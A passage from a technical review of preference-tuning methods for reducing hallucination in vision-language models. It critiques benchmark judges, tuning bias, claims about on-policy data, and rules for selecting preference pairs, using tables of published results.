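Changing the judge can change the conclusion. One of their models was trained on rejected answers written with most of the image hidden, and afterwards it mentioned 75.6% of the objects in an image, up from 68.1%. Its score from the text-only judge fell from 2.95 to 2.61, but its score from the judge that saw the image barely changed, from 2.75 to 2.71. A judge that counts correct details as made up will be biased against any dataset or loss that makes answers more detailed.

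Random mistakes by a judge make real gaps look smaller. If a judge misclassified 20% of answers at random, a true gap of 10 points would show up as 6. Newer benchmarks can have more accurate judges. In a check of 200 answers from *PVFH-Bench* (2026), which tests hallucinations induced by a question's premise, the judge agreed with people 95.5% of the time. With random errors at that rate, a 10-point gap would show up as about 9. The same check confirmed 95.3% of the labels for objects that were present and 99.1% for objects that were absent.

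Object HalBench has related problems. Amirloo and colleagues examined its scores and those of CHAIR, an older method for counting invented objects, and found both very noisy. Both methods also missed inventions in the descriptions they checked. A better score could therefore mean that a model has stopped making the kinds of error the method detects but still makes others.

### Hallucinating less by saying less

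A model can lower its hallucination rate by writing less. If every object it mentions has an independent 5% chance of being invented, 40% of descriptions that mention ten objects will contain at least one invention, compared with 23% of those that mention five. Consistent with this, *REVAL* (2025) found that BLIP2-Flan-T5-XL, which wrote short descriptions, was less prone to inventing objects than more advanced models that wrote long ones.

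A model can lower its hallucination rate by mentioning fewer objects, so AMBER also measures coverage, the share of an image's objects that the answer mentions. OPA-DPO lowered the hallucination rate of LLaVA-1.5-7B from 34.7% to 11.6%, but coverage also fell, from 51.6% to 47.9%. If the model had mentioned 7% fewer objects but been just as likely to get each one wrong, the hallucination rate would have fallen only to about 33%. Mentioning fewer objects could explain most of the improvement only if the model mainly dropped the objects it was likely to get wrong.

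Yang and colleagues describe the tuned model as slightly conservative. For an image of a young man sitting on concrete steps and looking at his phone, the model's description leaves out the phone. Whether the caution is worth the lost detail depends on what the user wants.

Changing one weight in the loss can move a model along this trade-off. OPA-DPO includes a term based on mDPO's comparison of intact and corrupted images. Raising this term's weight from 0.2 to 1.0 lowered the hallucination rate on AMBER from 11.6% to 9.3%, but coverage also fell, from 47.9% to 43.5%, and a fifth of the descriptions got stuck repeating themselves. On MMHal-Bench, the hallucination rate rose from 45% to 59%. A ranking based only on AMBER's hallucination rate would still favor the version with the higher weight.

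Comparisons at equal coverage avoid much of this problem. OPA-DPO adds a fine-tuning stage before preference training. Without that stage, coverage was 48.0%, almost the same as with it, but the hallucination rate was 22.6% instead of 11.6%. That gap is more than six standard errors, even without allowing for the fact that both models answered the same questions. In repeats with two model sizes and two amounts of data, the gap was between 10 and 15 points every time, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. However, the extra stage changes the model that preference training starts from, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either the dataset or the loss.

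### Unequal tuning

Researchers usually try many settings and report the best run, which favours whichever method gets more attempts. Amirloo and colleagues could try 432 settings for DPO and 324 each for IPO and SLiC, but the extra settings gave DPO very little advantage. If all the settings were equally good and the runs independent, the best of 432 runs would beat the average by about 3.0 standard deviations, and the best of 324 by about 2.9.

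The bias is much larger when only one method gets a search. The methods compared with VaPR got none, and neither did the imitation methods that Li, Lin and Pei compared with DPO. Comparisons with the starting model have the same problem, because it has only one version, while the tuned model may be the best of hundreds. Reported gains over the starting model are therefore probably too large, even where the comparison between losses is fair.

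Choosing settings by their scores on the test questions adds to the bias. Yang and colleagues tried seven combinations of masking and term weight on the 7-billion-parameter model and scored them on three of the benchmarks from their main comparison. The combination they kept had the highest MMHal-Bench score of the seven, and some of that lead may be due to chance. In their results for the 13-billion-parameter model, the rows for masking 10% and 70% of the image are identical in every column, which is probably a copying error.

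### The differences that remain

The gaps between DPO, IPO and SLiC on MMHal-Bench are far too small to interpret. The gaps on LLaVA-Bench and MM-Vet may be real, but one run of each loss isn't enough to tell. The gap in object recall is more convincing, because DPO and SLiC ended about 4 points above IPO, while the five similar runs differed by at most 1.6 points.

The best-supported effect of the loss comes from Wang and colleagues, who added an imitation term to DPO and reduced the share of responses without a readable answer from 16.4% to 0.4%. Even on a test of only 300 questions, the standard error of the 16.4% figure would be about 2 percentage points, and a missing answer is easy to detect.

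Among the datasets, RLHF-V stands out for its low LLaVA-Bench score, which was about 10 points below the scores for VLFeedback and POVID at equal size and was also low at full size. RLHF-V's lead on MMHal-V is less certain. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 2, its lead of 0.42 over POVID at equal size would be about one and a half standard errors, before accounting for the fact that both models answered the same questions. Object recall also fell, so some of that lead may come from less detailed answers.

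With 5,000 pairs each, VLFeedback and POVID differed by 1.2 points on LLaVA-Bench and 0.2 on MM-Vet, both well within the range of the five similar runs. Their gaps of 1.9 points on POPE and 3.8 on object recall are more likely to be real, but the POPE gap needs checking against the corrected labels.

VaPR's lead over POVID and SIMA was small, but the three datasets ranked in the same order on all four base models. If the datasets were equally good and the four results independent, that would happen about once in 216 times. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the consistent order, but a learning rate that suited VaPR could have produced it.

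These checks also weaken the premise that changing the loss has little effect on the scores. A benchmark with 96 questions may not reliably detect a difference of several points in hallucination rate between two losses. The small gaps between DPO, IPO and SLiC on MMHal-Bench are therefore consistent with no real difference, or with one large enough to matter to a developer.

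## Whether on-policy sampling explains the gains

SIMA, in which the model being tuned wrote both answers in every pair, was the weakest of the three datasets that Wadhawan and colleagues compared. Yang and colleagues nevertheless argue that DPO relies heavily on on-policy data. Their main example is RLAIF-V, which also takes its pairs from the tuned model and beat most earlier methods on hallucination benchmarks. If they are right, much of the difference between datasets depends on how likely the tuned model was to produce the answers, and a developer should check that likelihood first.

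### Three meanings of on-policy

In reinforcement learning, data are on-policy if the current model produced them, and they become off-policy once training changes the model. Online DPO comes closest to this standard. Pan and colleagues also count answers from a recent checkpoint as on-policy. Sampling from the current model throughout training is resource-intensive because a judge has to label the new answers as they appear.

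In a looser sense, "on-policy" covers answers sampled from the starting model. A developer can generate and label all of them before running ordinary DPO, but they become less representative of the model's output as it trains. *RLAIF-V* falls between the two senses, because the latest model generates new answers at the start of each round and DPO then trains on them.

Yang and colleagues use a third meaning, in which it doesn't matter who wrote the answer. They call an answer $y$ on-policy if

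$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x, m) > \epsilon$$

for some small positive threshold $\epsilon$. A person's answer can meet this condition, and so can GPT-4V's. A developer can also turn off-policy data into on-policy data without changing a word of it, by training the model until the answers become likely. The first stage of OPA-DPO is meant to do this.

Taken literally, the threshold favors short answers. If a model gives each token of an ordinary 100-token answer a probability of 0.6, the whole answer has a probability of about $7 \times 10^{-23}$. A strange ten-token answer with a probability of 0.1 per token has a probability of $10^{-10}$, so any threshold low enough to include the ordinary answer also includes the strange one. Yang and colleagues avoid this in their measurements by averaging log-probabilities over tokens.

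### The argument that DPO can't learn improbable answers

The argument starts from RLHF's penalty of $\beta$ times the divergence

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},$$

leaving out the prompt and image. It then has four steps:

1. Suppose an expert writes a chosen answer to which the reference policy gives almost no probability. If the tuned model gives it some fixed positive probability, that answer's term in the sum grows without limit as $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ approaches zero.
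2. No finite reward can outweigh an infinite penalty, so the best model gives the answer no probability.
3. DPO's loss has the same best model as the RLHF goal, so DPO can't teach the answer either.
4. PPO doesn't face this problem, because it learns only from answers that the current model writes.

Yang and colleagues add that, during training, a small rise in the probability of a very improbable answer is a large rise relative to the reference policy. The margin $M$ therefore grows, and the training signal weakens while the answer is still too improbable for the model to produce.

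Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) reach the same conclusion in *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation*. They derive it from the exact solution of the RLHF problem, which multiplies each answer's reference probability by a weight based on its reward. If the weight is bounded, an answer with a reference probability near zero still has a probability near zero in the solution.

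### Where the argument goes too far

The penalty is infinite only when $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is exactly zero. Language models calculate token probabilities with a softmax, which gives every token a positive probability, so every finite answer has one too. Suppose the reference policy gives an answer a probability of $e^{-100}$ and the tuned model gives it 1%, scaling down all other answers equally. The divergence is then about 0.94, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty is about 0.09, which is far from prohibitive.

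A weaker version of the argument still holds. For the best model to give that answer a probability of 1%, the answer's reward would have to be about 9.5 higher than that of the other answers. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people would then prefer it more than 99.99% of the time. In the exact solution, a very improbable answer therefore needs a very strong preference to reach even a small probability.

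But DPO treats each label as certain, so the implied reward has no upper limit and the bound that Yu, Xu and colleagues assume doesn't hold. The loss also doesn't directly penalize divergence. If training added the same amount to the log-probabilities of both answers, $M$ and the loss would stay the same, however far the model had moved. DPO is equivalent to the RLHF objective only if the data cover all the answers the models could give, and a few thousand pairs cover only a small fraction of them.

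The point about fading gradients is more useful, but how much it matters depends on how much of the answer is improbable. With $\beta = 0.1$, the weight on DPO's gradient falls to a tenth of its initial value when the margin reaches about 29. If the whole margin came from raising a chosen answer that started at a log-probability of −100, that answer would have reached only −71, which is still below the −51 of the ordinary 100-token answer in the earlier example.

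Most expert corrections, however, change only a few words. Suppose a model gives the wrong word a probability of 60% and the right one 1%, and the two answers are otherwise equally probable. The right word overtakes the wrong one at a margin of 4.1, when DPO still has about 80% of its starting strength, so nothing in the loss stops DPO from making such a correction.

Yu, Xu and colleagues also find that, after an off-policy update, the most probable hallucinated token remains more likely than the correct alternatives. But this result excludes the token that the update trains the model to produce. It therefore shows that the model may fail to learn other correct wordings of the answer, and leaves open whether it can learn the one in the data.

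### How far training moved the model

Expert corrections tend to be improbable under the model being tuned. *Aligning with Your Own Voice* (2026) compared two ways of correcting hallucinated image descriptions. In one, GPT-4V removed the errors and added detail. In the other, the model that wrote the description corrected it, using information about which parts were wrong. GPT-4V's corrections had large negative preference margins, which means they fitted the model's own distribution poorly, while the margins of the self-corrections centred near zero. This supports the premise that expert answers are off-policy, but it doesn't show how much that harms training.

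To measure the harm, Yang and colleagues took 200 answers that GPT-4V had revised heavily. The average log-probability per token of these answers hardly changed after DPO without the preliminary fine-tuning, but it rose clearly after the full OPA-DPO procedure. They also measured how far the models' next-token predictions had diverged on the same answers.

| Models compared | 7B, mean divergence | 13B, mean divergence |
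|---|---:|---:|
| Plain DPO, from the original model | 0.039 | 0.044 |
| Fine-tuning alone, from the original model | 0.276 | 0.174 |
| OPA-DPO, from the fine-tuned model | 0.025 | 0.036 |
| OPA-DPO, from the original model | 0.371 | 0.261 |

OPA-DPO moved the 7-billion-parameter model more than nine times as far from its starting point as plain DPO did. Yang and colleagues conclude that plain DPO can't close the gap between the original model and the expert revisions. But the preference stage of OPA-DPO moved the model even less than plain DPO did. Nearly all the movement came from fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate expert revisions and so should make such revisions more probable.

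The learning rates may explain part of the contrast. Fine-tuning started at $2\times10^{-5}$ and the preference stage at $10^{-6}$, twenty times lower. If plain DPO used the same low rate, it would have changed the model only slightly, even on easily learned data. Running plain DPO at several learning rates and values of $\beta$ would show whether the reference policy was limiting it.

The log-probabilities can't settle this either. An increase of 0.1 per token is hard to see on a plot, but over 100 tokens it adds 10 to the margin. Most of the margin could also have come from the rejected answers becoming less probable. Yang and colleagues don't report how the margins changed.

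### Fine-tuning, DPO or both

The strongest evidence in the same study is that hallucination falls substantially when fine-tuning comes before the preference stage. The study also includes results for the untuned model and for fine-tuning alone, so it is possible to check whether fine-tuning and preference training interact. The tuned models all used 4,800 training examples.

| Hallucination rate (%) | 7B, AMBER | 7B, Object HalBench | 13B, AMBER | 13B, Object HalBench |
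|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Untuned | 34.7 | 55.7 | 31.8 | 51.0 |
| Fine-tuning only | 23.2 | 28.0 | 21.4 | 31.3 |
| Preference stage only | 22.6 | 23.0 | 27.5 | 32.7 |
| Both | 11.6 | 13.0 | 12.8 | 16.3 |
| Drop from the preference stage, starting from the untuned model | 12.1 | 32.7 | 4.3 | 18.3 |
| Drop from the preference stage, starting from the fine-tuned model | 11.6 | 15.0 | 8.6 | 15.0 |

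If DPO fails because its chosen answers are improbable, it should work much better after fine-tuning has made them likely. For the smaller model on AMBER, the preference stage lowered the rate by about 12 points with or without fine-tuning first. The two stages seem to help separately, and their gains add up. The preference stage gave a bigger drop after fine-tuning in only one of the four columns, the larger model on AMBER.

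Relative reductions may be a better measure than percentage points, since a model that hallucinates less has less room to improve. On AMBER, the preference stage cut the smaller model's hallucinations by 35% without prior fine-tuning and by 50% with it. For the larger model, the cuts were 14% and 40%. On Object HalBench, the reduction with prior fine-tuning was larger for the larger model (48%, up from 36%) but smaller for the smaller one (54%, down from 59%). Fine-tuning first may therefore make DPO more effective, but the evidence is mixed, and the preference stage clearly reduced hallucinations without it.

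The fine-tuning also teaches the model to imitate 4,800 expert revisions and another set of good answers, which could help it even without DPO afterward. On AMBER, fine-tuning alone cut the smaller model's hallucination rate as much as the preference stage alone did. It also raised coverage of the objects in the image from 51.6% to 52.8%, whereas the preference stage alone lowered it to 48.0%.

Two tests could separate the explanations, but Yang and colleagues ran neither. The first is to run DPO before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning should help much less in that order if it works by making the chosen answers likely before DPO begins. The order should matter less if the model learns from the corrections, although the final stage might undo some of the earlier one. The second test is to follow fine-tuning with DPO on good answers to which the fine-tuned model still assigns low probability.

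Varying the amount of data doesn't show which explanation is right either. Doubling the examples from 2,400 to 4,800 lowered the smaller model's AMBER rate by 3.5 points with fine-tuning and 4.2 points without it, so plain DPO was evidently still learning something from the pairs that were supposed to be unlearnable.

### Why the published methods don't settle it

Yang and colleagues also compare released models. They distinguish methods that inject errors into good answers, such as POVID, from those that correct a model's errors, such as RLHF-V, and from RLAIF-V, which ranks the model's own answers. On AMBER, LLaVA-1.5-7B tuned with POVID hallucinated in 34.3% of its answers, barely less often than the untuned model, while RLAIF-V's rate was 16.2%. They attribute the difference to RLAIF-V's on-policy pairs and describe the other differences in data and training as minor.

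POVID takes its prompts from one dataset and RLAIF-V from seven, and their labels come from different models and methods. RLAIF-V also collects new answers between rounds, and POVID adds answers based on noisy images. Any of these differences could have contributed to the gap.

POVID is also a poor example of off-policy data. Its chosen answers come from LLaVA's instruction-tuning data, so Yang and colleagues count them as on-policy. The argument about improbable chosen answers therefore can't explain POVID's weak result. Yang and colleagues suggest instead that POVID's invented errors aren't the ones the model makes, so the model never learns to avoid its own mistakes. This explanation is plausible, but it concerns the rejected answers and doesn't involve an infinite penalty.

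Among the larger models, HSA-DPO's result is also hard to reconcile with the on-policy explanation. HSA-DPO uses expert corrections, which Yang and colleagues class as off-policy, yet its AMBER rate was 13.4%, close to the 12.8% for OPA-DPO. RLHF-V, which is in the same category as HSA-DPO, had a rate of 25.1%, so methods within a category can differ more than methods from different categories.

The published scores for POVID differ between papers. Yu, Xu and colleagues report a rate of 28.6% on AMBER and 36.7% on Object HalBench, while Yang and colleagues report 34.3% and 50.7%. Part of the gap between POVID and RLAIF-V may therefore come from which version of a model was tested and how.

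### What RLAIF-V's own tests show

RLAIF-V tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B with a 34-billion-parameter model as the labeller, which reduced the share of descriptions with an invented object on Object HalBench from 54.5% to 10.5%. In a separate run, OmniLMM-12B both wrote and labelled the answers. Its Object HalBench rate fell from 19.4% to 4.5%, and human evaluators found hallucinations in 35.6% of its answers, down from 52.7%. That run used no stronger model, so the improvement can't have come from distilling a better teacher.

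The project also tested whether the way answers were generated affected the results. Normally, the same model generates both answers in a pair with the same settings, which keeps their style similar. Training on such pairs gave a hallucination rate of 10.1% on Object HalBench. Dropping this requirement raised the rate to 25.7%, close to the 28.5% from training on RLHF-V's data, and lowered accuracy on AMBER's yes/no questions from 80.1% to 73.3%.

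A 15-point gap on a test of 300 descriptions is far too large to be chance. But the requirement makes the two answers resemble both each other and the tuned model's usual output. Both properties may help, and VaPR's minimally edited pairs suggest that similarity between the answers can be useful on its own. To isolate the effect of which model writes the answers, a developer would need to have one other model write both answers in every pair.

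*CroCo* (2026) ran this kind of test on multilingual text-only models. When EuroLLM-9B was trained on its own answers, DPO beat the baseline in 10 of 14 settings. With answers generated by aya-3B through the same pipeline, the gains were at most 1.7 points and often close to zero or slightly negative. *CroCo* attributes the gap to which model generated the answers rather than to their quality. But aya-3B is smaller and may well have produced worse answers, so a cleaner test would have used a different model whose answers were as good as EuroLLM-9B's.

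Accurate labels mattered at least as much as sampling in RLAIF-V's experiments. When the labeller judged whole answers from the model being tuned, instead of single claims, human agreement with its labels fell from 96.7% to 66.7%. The hallucination rate on Object HalBench rose from 20.6% to 53.1%, close to the untuned model's 54.5%. Pairs built from VLFeedback, whose answers come from many models but whose labels people agreed with 92.3% of the time, gave a much lower rate of 37.9%.

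### Replacing only the chosen answers

Yu, Xu and colleagues ran the most direct test on a vision-language model, tuning LLaVA-1.5-7B in two rounds. In the first round, each chosen answer was the reference answer from an existing dataset, and each rejected answer was a hallucinated one from the model. In the second, the updated model wrote five answers to every prompt, and a classifier estimated how likely each was to contain a hallucination. The least likely became the chosen answer and the most likely became the rejected one. They dropped prompts for which all five answers fell on the same side of the classifier's threshold.

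They then repeated the second round with the same rejected answers but put the reference answers back as the chosen ones. Both versions used the standard DPO loss.

| | Object HalBench, hallucinated descriptions (%) | MMHal-Bench, hallucination rate (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Untuned | 55.0 | 61 |
| After the first round | 48.7 | 50 |
| Second round, reference answers chosen | 24.3 | 48 |
| Second round, model's own answers chosen | 13.7 | 34 |

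Training with the model's own answers as the preferred ones gave a hallucination rate 10.7 points lower on Object HalBench, a gap of more than three standard errors. The 14-point gap on MMHal-Bench is about two standard errors. Both runs used the same prompts, rejected answers, starting model and loss, so this comparison is much better evidence for on-policy data than a comparison of released models.

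The second round used reference answers as the chosen answers and still halved the hallucination rate on Object HalBench, which is evidence against the claim that DPO can't learn from off-policy chosen answers. Some of that improvement may have come from the rejected answers, since the model had written those and DPO made them less probable. So a preference pair can be useful even if the model would never have written the chosen answer.

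Two other differences could have widened the gap. The reference answers had already served as chosen answers in the first round, so the model may have had little left to learn from them, while its own answers were new. The reference answers probably also differed more from the rejected answers in style and length than the model's own answers did. Yu, Xu and colleagues say the first round made answers much longer, which was its main purpose, and that another off-policy round led to repetition. Longer descriptions have more chances to mention an object that isn't there, and the ablation doesn't report coverage.

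### Online, offline and mixed DPO

Amirloo and colleagues tested on-policy data by having LLaVA 1.6-7B write new answers to the prompts in POVID or RLHF-V as it trained. The 34-billion-parameter model from the same family judged the answers. They compared this online DPO with ordinary DPO on the datasets' own pairs. They also tested mixed DPO, which used an existing pair half the time and a new one otherwise.

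| | Untuned | POVID, offline | POVID, online | POVID, mixed | RLHF-V, offline | RLHF-V, online | RLHF-V, mixed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| POPE | 86.41 | 88.09 | 86.49 | 88.03 | 83.86 | 85.40 | 85.57 |
| MMHal-Bench | 3.06 | 3.16 | 2.88 | 2.83 | 3.15 | 3.10 | 2.94 |
| MMHal-V | 2.71 | 3.07 | 2.94 | 3.10 | 3.26 | 3.27 | 3.16 |
| LLaVA-Bench | 78.96 | 78.63 | 82.61 | 82.75 | 70.58 | 79.66 | 78.46 |
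| MM-Vet | 43.94 | 40.60 | 43.26 | 42.80 | 37.16 | 41.01 | 41.10 |
| TextVQA | 64.22 | 64.56 | 64.88 | 64.93 | 64.75 | 64.94 | 65.06 |
| GQA | 64.22 | 64.12 | 64.31 | 64.47 | 62.89 | 64.05 | 64.10 |
| Object recall | 68.13 | 73.48 | 68.45 | 74.53 | 64.26 | 68.13 | 67.82 |

With RLHF-V's prompts, online DPO scored higher than offline DPO on every measure except MMHal-Bench, where the gap was negligible. It led by 9 points on LLaVA-Bench. With POVID's prompts, it gained 4 points on LLaVA-Bench and 2.7 on MM-Vet, but lost 1.6 on POPE and 5 on object recall.

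Online DPO generally left the model close to where it started, which may explain most of this pattern. Staying close helped on RLHF-V, where the offline pairs reduced helpfulness and recall, but hurt on POVID, where they improved POPE and recall. The online scores for POPE and recall on POVID were almost identical to the untuned model's. The LLaVA-Bench result on POVID doesn't fit this explanation, because online DPO raised that score while offline DPO left it about the same.

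Amirloo and colleagues suggest that the model's own answers sometimes give a weaker signal about hallucination than POVID's deliberate errors. Mixed DPO on POVID kept both the POPE and recall gains from the existing pairs and the LLaVA-Bench gain from the new on-policy pairs. If on-policy sampling explained the benefits of good data, replacing half the on-policy pairs with existing ones should have made the model worse.

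Online DPO also changed the source of the labels. RLHF-V's pairs contain human corrections, but the online version used labels from a larger model instead. To test the effect of this judge, Amirloo and colleagues replaced it with the 7-billion-parameter model on POVID's prompts. MM-Vet fell from 43.26 to 40.73, and MMHal-V fell from 2.94 to 2.72, about the same as the untuned model's score. The answers still came from the current model, so sampling alone hadn't produced the improvement on MMHal-V.

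Another experiment in the same study more cleanly compares sampling from the current model with sampling from the starting model. The team kept 5,000 of POVID's prompts and chosen answers and had the model write new rejected answers with most of the image hidden. The model wrote these answers before training in one version and during training in the other.

Sampling from the current model changed POPE from 88.75 to 88.83 and MM-Vet from 43.40 to 43.12. LLaVA-Bench fell by 1.3 points and recall by 1.5, both within the range of the five similar runs described earlier. MMHal-V rose from 2.71 to 2.99, which is about one standard error if individual ratings have a standard deviation of 2. Generating this kind of rejected answer in advance worked about as well as generating it throughout training.

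### DPO on another model's data

In their work on rubric rewards, Yu, Hong and colleagues tested a severe mismatch between model and data. They tuned Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B on MMPR, which Wang and colleagues had built from the answers of InternVL models, and compared three methods: plain DPO, DPO with an imitation term, and a two-stage method that fine-tuned the model on the chosen answers before running DPO. The two-stage method is essentially OPA-DPO's idea applied to a newer and larger model.

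Plain DPO converged slowly, and its training was unstable. With the imitation term, the loss fell quickly, then slowly, then quickly again, perhaps because the model was first learning the format of the new answers. The two-stage method trained most smoothly and ended with the lowest loss and the highest reward accuracy, which is the share of pairs with a positive margin.

These results show only how well each method fitted the training pairs, and the ablation includes no benchmark scores for the three models. Fitting the pairs well doesn't guarantee a good model. In experiments by Wadhawan and colleagues, a model trained on POVID's pairs quickly reached a reward accuracy of 100%, but training on VaPR's harder pairs led to better scores.

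The very low $\beta$ of 0.001 makes the loss curves harder to interpret. At that setting, even a margin of 100 reduces the loss only from 0.693 to 0.644, so plain DPO's loss would fall slowly on well-matched data too. Such a small $\beta$ also hardly keeps the model close to the reference policy, so if plain DPO still did poorly, the divergence penalty is probably not the reason.

A separate experiment by Yu, Hong and colleagues shows that on-policy pairs can make a model worse. They sampled 32 answers per prompt from the model being tuned and built two sets of preference pairs. Pairs based only on the outcome lowered the model's average over three benchmarks from 81.1 to 75.8, while pairs based on question-specific checklists raised it to 82.7. Both sets came from the same model's answers, so the difference came from how the team selected and labelled them.

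### When off-policy data work better

The benefit of on-policy data may also depend on what the model has already learned. In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) tuned three text-only models in two rounds. Each round used either the model's own answers or existing answers from UltraFeedback, and the same reward model labelled both. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

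| Training data | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Off-policy | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| On-policy | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Off-policy, then off-policy | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Off-policy, then on-policy | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |

For Llama-3, on-policy data were better in both rounds, and two on-policy rounds gave the highest score overall, 44.5. Zephyr, which had only had supervised fine-tuning, gained more than twice as much from off-policy data as from on-policy data in the first round. After that off-policy round, it gained another 12.5 points from on-policy data but only 3 from more off-policy data. Phi-2, the smallest of the three models, got worse after a first round of training on its own answers.

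Sun and colleagues explain this by dividing training into two stages. In the first stage, a model needs varied answers to learn what people prefer, and other models can supply more variety than it can. In the second, it gains more from high-quality answers close to its own. A simpler possibility is that a weak model's answers are all poor, so choosing the better of two teaches it little. Off-policy data also raised Zephyr's average answer length from 824 to 1,903, although the win rate adjusts for length.

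Like Zephyr, LLaVA-1.5 had instruction tuning but no preference tuning, so the two-stage account suggests starting it on off-policy data. Yu, Xu and colleagues did this. Their first round lengthened the model's answers, and their second removed most of the hallucinations. But RLAIF-V started the same model on its own answers and got a much lower hallucination rate than with RLHF-V's corrections. The two datasets had different prompts and labels, so that result doesn't refute the account. Testing it would require training one vision-language model on all four orders of on-policy and off-policy data, with the same prompts and judge throughout.

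## What makes a preference pair useful

Even when the model being tuned writes every answer, the developer has to choose the prompts, decide which answers to pair and judge which answer in each pair is better. Three studies varied parts of this process under plain DPO, and their results help show which parts of the data matter.

### Selecting pairs by final answer or by checklist

Yu, Hong and colleagues compared selecting preference pairs by final answer with selecting them by checklist, which they call rDPO. Both sets of pairs came from Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B's own answers to questions in the AI2D (diagrams), ChartQA (charts) and M3CoT training sets.

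Several strong models draft a checklist separately, and another prompt merges the drafts, keeping the items that most of them include. Each item has a claim to check, the right answer and a weight $w_k$ from 1 to 3. Essential items cover what the question asks. Additional items cover supporting facts and intermediate steps. A judge model then gives every item a credit $s_k$ of 0, 0.5 or 1. It does this three times, and the median counts. The answer's score is

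$$r = \sum_k w_k s_k.$$

One question shows a table of red and green marbles and asks for the probability that a randomly picked marble isn't red. The essential item is the answer, 4/11, which has a weight of 3. Two additional items, weighted 1 each, are the total of 11 marbles and the 4 that aren't red. A response that gets all three items right scores 5. Another response counts 11 marbles correctly but misses some of the red ones and concludes 8/11, so it scores 1.

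Five rules turn the scores into pairs:

1. The chosen answer gets full credit on the essential items, except for at most one half credit, and doesn't repeat itself or mix languages.
2. The rejected answer gets no credit on at least one essential item, or half credit on at least two.
3. The two scores differ by at least a fixed amount.
4. Each question supplies at most four pairs, the ones with the largest differences in score.
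5. No answer appears more than twice in the dataset.

Requiring a minimum score difference can exclude useful pairs. Yu, Hong and colleagues set the minimum to 5 in a later experiment, which would exclude the pair of marble answers because their scores differ by only 4. The right answer could then be paired only with an answer that missed every item, although the model might learn more from the near miss.

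| | Untuned | Pairs selected by final answer | Pairs selected by checklist |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI2D | 84.10 | 78.53 | 85.95 |
| ChartQA | 82.32 | 75.48 | 83.02 |
| M3CoT | 77.00 | 73.45 | 79.11 |
| Average | 81.14 | 75.82 | 82.69 |

Training used the same objective (plain DPO with $\beta = 0.5$ and no imitation term), learning rate and batch size for both sets. But the sets could differ in size, because each rule drops questions for which it finds no valid pair. Many pairs can be lost this way. In *Q-Reflector* (2026), which trains a model to check actions on a computer interface from before-and-after images, 880 inputs could have supplied two pairs each but yielded only 559 pairs of correct and incorrect verdicts. A larger set also means more training, so some of the 6.9-point gap between the two rules could come from size. Size alone doesn't easily explain why one set raised all three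 scores and the other lowered them all.

The gap between the rules is unlikely to be due to chance. If each test had only 1,000 questions, the standard error of the difference between two of these averages would be about 1 point. The checklist model's 1.55-point lead over the untuned model is less certain, especially because each method had only one training run.

### Why correct answers can make poor training data

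A correct final answer can follow from bad reasoning. Suppose a model reasons correctly about a four-choice question 20% of the time and otherwise guesses. It will pick the right option 40% of the time, and half of those answers will be lucky guesses. A developer who marks all the correct answers as chosen rewards bad reasoning too. *Q-Reflector* similarly warns that correct verdicts don't guarantee correct explanations.

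Guessing probably isn't the whole explanation. ChartQA fell the most, and its questions usually ask for a number or a word, which is harder to guess than one of four options. The checklist method also has rules against repetitive answers and overuse of the same answer. If the other set lacked those rules, they may explain part of the gap.

Selecting pairs by correctness can still help. Wang and colleagues built pairs from M3CoT's training questions, and plain DPO on those pairs raised InternVL2-8B's direct score from 59.3 to 75.8. Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B started at 77.0 on the same benchmark. Pairs that separate right answers from wrong ones may improve a weaker model a lot, while a stronger model may need pairs that show what is wrong with an answer.

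The model being tuned wrote the answers for both sets, so on-policy sampling isn't enough on its own. This comparison had no off-policy set, so it doesn't test whether on-policy sampling is necessary.

On M3CoT, the two rules led to scores 5.7 points apart. Wang and colleagues compared ten losses on the same benchmark, and the gap between the best and worst scores was almost 12 points across all ten but at most 4.1 points among the five margin losses. The models and training data were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the choice of pairs can matter more than the choice among similar losses and less than the choice between a good loss and a bad one.

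### A larger test of the checklist

Yu, Hong and colleagues then used checklists for a much broader range of questions and scored the model on an in-house benchmark. The untuned model averaged 59.48, but its answers were long and full of formatting. When they instructed it to be concise, the average fell to 52.36. They then trained it with rDPO on concise answers, and the average rose to 61.01.

The method scored 8.65 points higher than the concise baseline but only 1.53 higher than the original model, so the comparison with the baseline makes it look better. Compared with the original model, perception improved by 6.6 points, reasoning was almost unchanged and knowledge fell by 0.7. Recovering the points that the concise baseline lost is useful to a developer who wants short answers, but it doesn't mean the pairs taught the model much that it didn't already know.

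The improvement over the untuned model also depended on training in three rounds, each with a new reference policy. The same experiment included versions with other parts removed or changed.

| Version | Average | Change from full method |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full method | 61.01 | |
| One round of DPO instead of three | 59.27 | −1.74 |
| No distinction between essential and additional items | 58.36 | −2.65 |
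| No limit on reusing answers | 59.34 | −1.67 |
| Pairs with the smallest allowed difference in score | 59.96 | −1.05 |
| Randomly selected pairs above the minimum difference | 60.76 | −0.25 |

With one round, the model scored slightly below the untuned model. Updating the reference policy changes the margin for the same pair of answers, so the score of 61.01 can't be attributed entirely to the data.

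Removing the distinction between essential and additional items had the largest effect. In another of the team's examples, the question is how many planes are visible. The correct count has a weight of 3, and naming each of the three planes adds 1. An answer with the right count and no names scores 3, and so does one that names every plane but miscounts them. The rules about essential items separate these two answers even though their totals are equal.

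These are single runs on a private benchmark, so the 0.25-point gap between the largest and random differences means very little. Tests of the other rules give somewhat better evidence that the details of selection matter, even when the same model supplies the answers.

### Prompts and chosen answers

Amirloo and colleagues started with 5,000 pairs from VLFeedback and used DPO to tune LLaVA 1.6-7B. They then replaced each rejected answer with a version of the chosen answer to which GPT-4 had added realistic errors. This removed differences in style between models and made it easier to vary the prompts and chosen answers.

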